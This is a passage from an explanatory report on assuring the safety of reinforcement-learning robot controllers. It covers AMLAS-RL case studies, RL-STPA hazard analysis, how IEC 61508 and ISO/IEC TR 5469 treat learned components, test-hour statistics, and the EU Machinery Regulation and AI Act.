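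To address the rebutting defeater, the developers would have to change the vehicle or the claim. They could retrain the policy, or they could narrow the operating domain so that missions never begin within 0.3 m of an obstacle. If they narrowed the domain, they would also have to show that the vehicle doesn't get into the same difficulty by driving that close to an obstacle during a mission. Most of the undercutting defeaters require better evidence instead.

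Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence from such doubts as a research topic. In many cases, engineers simply judge whether each doubt is still significant after they have dealt with it, which makes the missing bystanders important. Engineers using AMLAS assume that the requirements given to the learned component are correct and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. A developer could therefore complete all six stages perfectly for a vehicle with no requirement to avoid people.

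### The QCar: a safety case written afterwards

Sivakumar's 2024 thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied AMLAS to an RL policy that another team had already finished. The thesis comes from York University in Toronto, which has no connection with the University of York in England. Complete safety cases are rarely public, partly because they can reveal sensitive designs. They can also be very long. Sivakumar notes that one for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents.

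The policy drives the QCar, a scale-model car made by Quanser, through a crossroads without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approach at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. Some drive cautiously and others aggressively, but the policy's inputs don't identify which are which. The policy decides whether to slow down or go first, while a conventional controller steers.

Sivakumar's hazard analysis led to two safety goals, preventing collisions and unintended acceleration. One resulting requirement is that the car avoid collisions in at least 96% of cases. Like the York thresholds, this figure is only illustrative, since it would allow one crash in every 25 crossings.

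The safety case covers only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS. It omits the stages on training data, learning and independent verification, which Sivakumar considers highly unlikely to be relevant to a system that its developers had already trained and tested. Without those stages, the case does not show how far to trust the policy. Its evidence comes from the original team's published results, including four scenarios at the crossroads. It uses the same results to support both the requirements in stage 2 and the integrated car in stage 6.

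One robustness requirement is that the car must perform as expected in every situation it may meet within its operating domain, and four scenarios cannot establish that. The 96% target is also weaker because Sivakumar wrote it after the results were available. In AMLAS-RL, the requirements are written first and a separate team tests them, which is how the York vehicle came to fail.

### Bragg and Habli: a policy that keeps learning

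The York vehicle and the QCar both have policies that have stopped learning. Bragg and Habli proposed an argument in 2018 for systems that continue to learn in use. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others:

- the system's present configuration is safe;
- it can change its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty without creating a new hazard;
- if it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state;
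- the fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli leave all four claims without evidence because their paper covers only the argument's structure. They suggest watching for leading indicators, which are signs, before any accident, that a system is drifting towards danger. They also warn that too many constraints on learning can make a system less safe, because it may never find the safest course of action.

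AMLAS-RL is far more practical, since each stage specifies documents to produce and tests to run. Most of the effort goes into supporting the claim that the present configuration is safe. The 2018 argument is a useful reminder that the York example lacks a fail-safe state. The delivery vehicle has no rule for stopping and calling for help if it gets stuck beside the obstacle, so it continues until its energy runs out.

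A policy that keeps learning would also undermine most of the York evidence, because every update would restart the count of verification missions.

### RL-STPA: dividing the mission to find hazards

The test near the obstacle exposed the York vehicle's weakness, but the paper doesn't explain how the verification team chose that test. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to find such tests. It adapts system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than to a broken part. Analysts draw a diagram of a system's controllers and ask how each control action could lead to harm. They have little to draw for an end-to-end policy, because one network does everything between the sensors and the motors.

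Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission, using the example of a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone's policy learned the whole mission at once, but they test it separately on three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they list four unsafe actions: failing to avoid a tree, swerving when no tree is there, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly.

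They then look for conditions that cause these actions. In one test, the drone has to get past a tree to reach a target, with 20 runs at each wind speed.

| Wind | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air, a cluster of three trees lowered the success rate to 90%. The trajectories showed that the drone reacted too weakly to the cluster. In a 9 m/s wind, it sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly. These findings are more useful to a developer than an overall success rate because they suggest what to change in training.

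The evidence doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s among obstacles like those in training. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum, and the team's own analysis lists this as a hazard. But according to the slides for an earlier talk, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), the drone kept the minimum separation in the baseline test.

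To improve the policy, the team trained it in progressively stronger wind, with 3 million timesteps at each level, and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space, but according to the slides, adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If the retrained drone also made 20 runs, this improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But a policy's success in the wind it was trained for is little evidence that it can handle disturbances nobody thought to include. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

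### Generating harder tests

Another York team has automated part of the search. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model on a laptop to write test layouts from a description of the robot, its requirements and its surroundings. Another model criticises each layout, and a simulator runs the improved version. If the robot struggles, the system generates similar layouts; otherwise, it tries something new. It then groups the difficult cases to identify the conditions they share.

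Hodge and colleagues report that this automated search finds more edge cases and hazards than their baseline methods. A similar search could have produced the York vehicle's near-obstacle test, along with others that nobody had considered. As with adaptive stress testing, though, the share of its tests that fail does not estimate the vehicle's failure rate, so a safety case would still need random missions.

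### From simulation to a physical robot

Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task on a physical robot, such as the four-wheeled Husky research vehicle, after training it in the Gazebo simulator. They would then need evidence that the simulator behaves like the real robot, which the first example assumed.

Some of the same researchers had worked with a physical robot before the AMLAS-RL paper, though it was an arm rather than a vehicle. University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes an RL-controlled arm for clearing out old gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. The team built a mock glovebox and analysed how the arm's functions could fail. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) add in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* that the requirements covered correct sorting, safe handling, reliable completion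 and keeping the glovebox intact. The equipment included 3D-printed fuel pellets and a makeshift glass wall that could interfere with the cameras.

The safety case for this arm would need evidence about how accurate Gazebo's physics is and how closely the simulated glovebox matches the real one. In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos were still planning to apply AMLAS more fully. Neither account gives a success or failure rate for the arm.

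## How functional safety standards and EU machinery law treat learned controllers

Imrie and colleagues set their own pass marks for the York delivery vehicle, and nobody outside the project had to accept the result. Before selling a robot in Europe, a company has to follow a legal procedure, and it usually relies on published safety standards to show that the machine is safe. Committees wrote most of those standards with relays, sensors and hand-written programs in mind. How the standards treat an RL policy depends mainly on what the policy does in the robot.

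### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, which come from wear or damage, from systematic failures. Manufacturers can count random hardware failures across many identical parts, so the standard limits their rate and sets a numerical limit for each safety integrity level (SIL).

A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions, and only changing one of these eliminates it. If a programmer enters a braking distance in metres where the program expects feet, every robot with that program will brake too late. Nobody can measure the rate of undiscovered mistakes, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods instead. Its tables list software techniques, from coding standards to formal proof, and recommend them more strongly at higher safety integrity levels.

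The failure rates attached to each safety integrity level (SIL) apply only to hardware. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the standards also never define how effective the software techniques have to be. A SIL 2 rating for a program therefore describes how its developers worked and does not give the program a failure rate.

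A frozen network, meaning one that has stopped learning, fits this scheme poorly. It never wears out, but its developers expect it to produce wrong outputs for some fraction of its inputs.

### Where a network's errors belong

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, would count a neural network's errors toward the limit on random dangerous failures set by the safety integrity level (SIL). They treat machine learning as a complicated form of curve fitting, and a fitted curve misses some points even when the software runs correctly.

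Suppose the scanner, safety computer and brakes of a PL d robot account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a neural network were also part of the stopping function, it could add at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With one person an hour in the robot's path, the network could miss no more than about seven people in 10 million. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate in common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, which is at least 1,400 times that limit.

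*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to derive a failure probability for a neural network and the computer that runs it. Engineers would start with the network's error on test data, use a statistical bound to allow for worse performance on new data, and then add the computer's failure probability. The paper conjectures that they could treat the result like the failure probability of a hardware part, which changes with temperature.

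Adler and Klaes take the opposite view, reading the standards to mean that a network's errors are systematic, like all other software faults. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) compares biased training data and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, since all of these come from an imperfect design process. It adds that IEC 61508 is not explicit about machine learning.

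Both answers describe something real. For a deterministic network, let e(x) be 1 if the network makes a dangerous error on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(x) be the probability of meeting that input in use. The error rate is

Σ P(x) e(x)

After training, a network makes the same error e(x) every time it receives input x, and only a change to the network removes that error. This matches the definition of a systematic failure. The randomness is in P(x), the probability of input x, which depends on the site. Suppose a network misses every crouching person but no standing ones. Its error rate is 0.1% in an office where one person in 1,000 is crouching, and 5% in a warehouse where one picker in 20 is crouching at a low shelf.

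Treating the errors as random also makes repeated checks look more reliable than they are. If each camera image had an independent 5% chance of missing the picker, ten images in a row would all miss about once in ten trillion encounters. But a network that can't recognise a crouching person will miss them in all ten. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which analyses a network that detects signs, models each missed image as a random failure, but acknowledges that the network is deterministic and so, in the worst case, consistently gives the wrong answer.

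A stochastic policy adds some randomness, because it may avoid a person on one occasion and not on the next, but the probabilities come from training. It makes most sense to treat a network's errors as systematic faults whose frequency engineers have to measure separately for each operating domain.

### The table entry on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508's table of software design techniques marks an often-cited entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", as not recommended for SIL 2 to 4. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites this entry and argues that the standards forbid or strongly discourage statistical machine learning in safety functions, partly because they treat its training as "dynamic reconfiguration", the next entry in the table.

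The standard's own explanation of the entry is much narrower, describing AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a control system. For example, a program might detect a broken wheel encoder and reconfigure the robot's software to work without it, which would make the robot's behaviour hard to predict. Braband and Schäbe point out that a network built into the controller is a feature of the system, not a reaction to its faults. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor.

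A navigation policy that stopped learning before deployment therefore falls outside both entries, while one that adjusts its own parameters on the robot is much closer to dynamic reconfiguration. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, similarly distinguishes learning by an individual robot from regular updates that the developer manages. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of that report, adds that both entries are under review for future editions.

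Even without a ban, a network in a safety function still has to satisfy the standard's other tables. TR 5469 goes through these tables one by one. Most of the techniques they list work for the software libraries that run a network, but they work less well for the trained network itself, where coding standards are very difficult to apply and formal proof can cover only small portions. Tracing requirements is also hard. A requirement to detect every pedestrian, for instance, means defining all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

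### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. It proposes sorting each use of AI by what the AI does in the system and by how far existing standards can deal with it. The role determines the usage level. (The examples are illustrative.)

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A policy that alone keeps the robot from hitting people |
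| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network that reports a dirty scanner lens |
| B1 | Development tool for a function in which AI can make decisions | A tool that trains the network in a safety function |
| B2 | Development tool for a function in which AI can't make decisions | A language model that proposes test layouts |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A navigator that changes how often the scanner stops the robot |
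| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A label reader isolated from the drive |

The technology class depends on the methods available for building and reviewing the AI. Developers can build and review Class I AI with existing standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional methods that supply the missing evidence. For Class III, neither the standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

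At levels A1 to C, Class I components follow existing standards, Class II components need extra requirements, and Class III components have no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning while in use.

One component can contain parts from several classes. The numerical libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A braking curve with two fitted parameters could be Class I because an engineer can compare it with the physics, but nobody can review a navigation policy's parameters in that way.

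The boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether developers can find convincing methods, so they must develop much of a policy's safety argument before they can classify it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) nevertheless starts the design of a safety system that contains AI with the usage level, then reviews the technology class.

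### One robot in three designs

The usage levels can be applied to a robot that drives at 1.5 m/s among warehouse workers and navigates with a frozen RL policy.

| Design | What protects people | Level of the policy | Available route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy behind a certified stop | Scanner, safety controller and brakes | D or C | Existing standards for the stop |
| Policy with monitor and backup | Monitor, switch and backup controller | D or C, if all three are conventional | Existing standards for all three |
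| Policy alone | The policy | A1 | Extra requirements if Class II, none if Class III |

When a robot has a certified stop, it is not obvious whether its navigation policy belongs at level C or D. TR 5469 lists an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. Every navigation policy does this, so on a strict reading none of them reaches level D. A designer can reasonably argue for D if the stop would reduce the risk enough even with a policy that constantly drove at people. If the safety case relies on the policy rarely driving at people, the policy belongs at C.

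The level can also differ between hazards. The same policy might be at level D for collisions with standing workers and at A1 for the edge of a loading dock, which the scanner can't detect.

A monitor and backup controller fit the architectures that TR 5469 recommends, such as a backup built without AI or a supervisor that limits the system to safe actions. The policy stays outside the safety function only if the protective parts don't depend on it. On Astrobee, the policy and the backup shared a position estimate, so they were not fully separate. A learned monitor that decides when to switch would be at usage level A1. A legged robot's learned balance controller would be too, because the robot depends on it to stop safely.

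If the policy is the only protection, its developers have to show that it belongs in Class II. AMLAS-RL could supply some of the additional methods, but its worked example ended with a vehicle that did not meet its requirements.

### The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

The planned successor to TR 5469 is a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike TR 5469, it will include requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a listing for Part 1, they will cover risk factors, development processes, methods and architectures in three situations:

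- AI inside a safety function, such as a policy that alone protects people;
- a conventional safety function around an AI system, such as a certified stop around a policy;
- AI tools that help to design or verify a safety function.

Manufacturers would use the series together with existing functional safety standards, so a certified stop would still have to meet its performance level. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The published summaries list only the subjects of the requirements, so they don't show what evidence a policy at level A1 would need.

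The comment period on the committee draft of TS 22440 Part 3, which contains examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) listing *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. The series was therefore very probably still unpublished in December 2026, and no manufacturer could claim to meet it.

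### Three million hours

The rule of three applies to hours as well as to runs and miles. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate, a manufacturer that relies on testing alone can show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ per hour after T failure-free hours, where

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

| Level | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One robot, non-stop | 1,000 robots, 6,000 hours a year each |
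|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 18 days |
| SIL 2 (PL d) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 6 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 5 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 50 years |

A single dangerous failure raises the requirement for SIL 2 from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure as the table for SIL 4, 300 million hours, but their figure for SIL 1 is 3 million, ten times the table's. They conclude that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice, so assessors have to analyse the model itself.

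A fleet of 1,000 robots could reach 3 million operating hours in six months, but the company would have to run them around people before it had shown they were safe. Hours spent in an empty building at night would add little evidence of safety, and retraining the policy would restart the count.

At the speed of Xu and colleagues' training runs, 40 graphics processors could simulate 3 million hours in about eight days. That would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the sim-to-real gap would remain.

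### Ways to need fewer hours

#### Assurance cases instead of method tables

Adler and Klaes argue against adding tables of recommended AI techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) to IEC 61508, although this would be the simplest change to the standard. The new techniques would have to work as well for AI as the existing ones do for ordinary programs, but the standards don't define how well the existing ones work. The failure rates of current neural networks are also far above the SIL targets.

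They propose assurance cases instead, in which the developer chooses measures for a particular robot and argues that they are sufficient for that robot. This makes the argument's assumptions visible. (A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety.) For example, an infrared camera may detect workers by their body heat. If thick clothing could block the heat, the supplier states that the camera works only when workers' clothing lets enough heat through, and the robot's manufacturer has to restrict what workers wear or add another sensor.

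This suits learned controllers better than a fixed table, but it is harder for the assessor, who has to judge an argument as well as check a list of techniques. It can't make up for missing evidence either. The York safety case showed that its third requirement lacked support near obstacles, but the team would still have needed more missions to gather that evidence.

#### Credit for architecture

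TR 5469 prefers an architecture that can tolerate a failure to one that depends only on better AI. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a policy would hit somebody once in 100 hours if nothing intervened, and an independent stop fails on one demand in 10,000. The combined rate is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Showing that the policy causes fewer than one such event per 100 hours takes about 300 hours of operation without an event, which one robot can complete in less than two weeks. The evidence for the stop comes from component failure data and established design methods, so nobody has to test the whole robot for 3 million hours.

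The calculation assumes that the policy and the stop fail independently. If one in 100 of the policy's dangerous errors came from a position fault that also disabled the stop, these shared failures alone would occur once every 10,000 hours, 100 times the target rate.

Using several networks helps less if they tend to miss the same people. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the second network also missed a tenth of the people the first one missed, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. TR 5469 suggests making the networks' failures less alike by using different development teams, training data, sensors and hardware.

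#### Bayesian use of prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets a team combine test hours with what it already had reason to believe. Suppose simulation, design reviews and an earlier version of the robot justify a 90% probability that a policy's dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a 10% probability that it is 10⁻⁴. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the policy has the higher rate is

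0.1e^(−0.0001T) / [0.1e^(−0.0001T) + 0.9e^(−0.0000001T)]

After 30,000 hours, this is about 0.6%. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, could cover 30,000 hours in about 18 days, while 3 million hours would take five years.

But the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the worse possibility were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same 30,000 hours would leave a 7.6% probability that the rate is ten times the target. Testing takes much longer to rule out a moderately dangerous policy than a very dangerous one. Most of the confidence in the final figure comes from the original 90% estimate. If that estimate rests on simulation, an assessor needs evidence that the simulator matches the robot before accepting the estimate.

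### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation covers software, autonomous systems and AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body that follows European work on occupational risks. The old directive required manufacturers to prevent software faults from creating hazards, but its supporting standards assumed that software was programmed in detail.

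Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but Annex I of the regulation lists a few categories that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to provide a safety function. Another is machinery with built-in systems of this kind, though the notified body then assesses only those systems.

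If a certified stop protects people, the navigation policy doesn't provide the safety function, so it falls outside these categories even if it keeps learning. If the policy is the only thing protecting people, it does provide the safety function, and it clearly needs assessment by a notified body if it also keeps learning in use. It is harder to determine whether a policy that protects people but stopped learning before the sale needs that assessment.

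On a narrow reading, such a policy isn't self-evolving, because its response to a given input doesn't change during use. The law's history supports this reading, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems that ensure safety functions, while the final text refers instead to self-evolving behaviour.

On a broad reading, behaviour that evolved during training counts even after training has ended. The regulation's reasons for stricter treatment include opacity and dependence on data, and both apply to a frozen network. The narrow reading fits the words better but has an odd result. A manufacturer could approve its own frozen policy with hundreds of thousands of parameters, while a small network that adjusted one braking setting in use would need assessment by a notified body.

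The line is harder to draw when a robot never learns by itself but regularly receives a retrained policy from its manufacturer, perhaps every month. Until an authority or a court settles the question, the cautious course for a manufacturer whose frozen policy protects people is to involve a notified body.

The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A conventional limit outside the policy, like the safety filters for ships and legged robots, is a practical way to meet the first requirement.

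### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, could have applied to the same robot as the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer might then have had to assess an AI safety component under the first law and the whole machine under the second.

The EU AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a different section of the act's Annex I. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

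The obligations will return as health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP gives the deadline as 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

The regulation's general safety requirements apply in full during that gap, although it has no harmonised standards for AI yet. Following a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity. EUROGIP explains that manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, where these cover the relevant requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Non-binding documents such as TR 5469 therefore matter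 in practice.

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that a product doesn't need third-party assessment solely because it contains high-risk AI, if the law for that product lets manufacturers use harmonised standards instead. A self-evolving safety component still needs third-party assessment, because the Machinery Regulation itself requires a notified body to assess it.

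The meaning of "self-evolving" may also matter under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act treated an AI safety component as high-risk only if the product also had to undergo third-party assessment. If the same test decides which systems the Commission's new requirements cover, a frozen policy could be exempt from both those requirements and assessment by a notified body under the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

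### Six British bodies on inspection robots

EU law no longer sets the requirements for robots in British nuclear plants or beside British railways. On 2 September 2024, the University of Manchester asked six regulatory and assurance bodies what evidence they would expect for autonomous inspection robots: the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) groups the answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell which body asked for what.

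For learned controllers, the bodies' most relevant request was that safety tests show the AI and the safety system are independent. A certified stop function around the policy fits this request well, but a policy that serves as its own safety system can't meet it. The bodies also wanted evidence covering both normal operation and fallback modes, proof that operators can intervene, and tests in both simulation and the real world. They expected developers to start writing the safety case early in the design and to state in it their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

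Some of the challenges they raised concern off-the-shelf robots. A component may not meet the safety standards of its new setting, and giving a robot a new task may take it beyond its original safety limits.

Mixed groups from industry, universities and the regulators then discussed four robots:

- For a wheeled robot that looks for landslips beside a railway, the group wanted a high-integrity safety system, such as lidar, to prevent collisions. It also raised trespassers, whom human operators often handle better.
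- For a robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material, the group wanted safety claims limited to the autonomous parts of the system and hardware that could compensate for software errors. The robot has a separate safety agent, which its developers verify with formal methods.
- For two underwater robots that inspect the poles of a pier, the group wanted evidence that they could adapt to different conditions and repeat the task without getting worse at it.
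- For a drone that finds and puts out fires, the group wanted the safety case to cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reusable templates for such safety cases, which could save developers time and help them agree with regulators on what to provide. The workshop covered autonomy in general, not RL specifically, and its report gives no acceptable failure rates or minimum test hours. A developer would still have to agree on those with the regulator for each robot.
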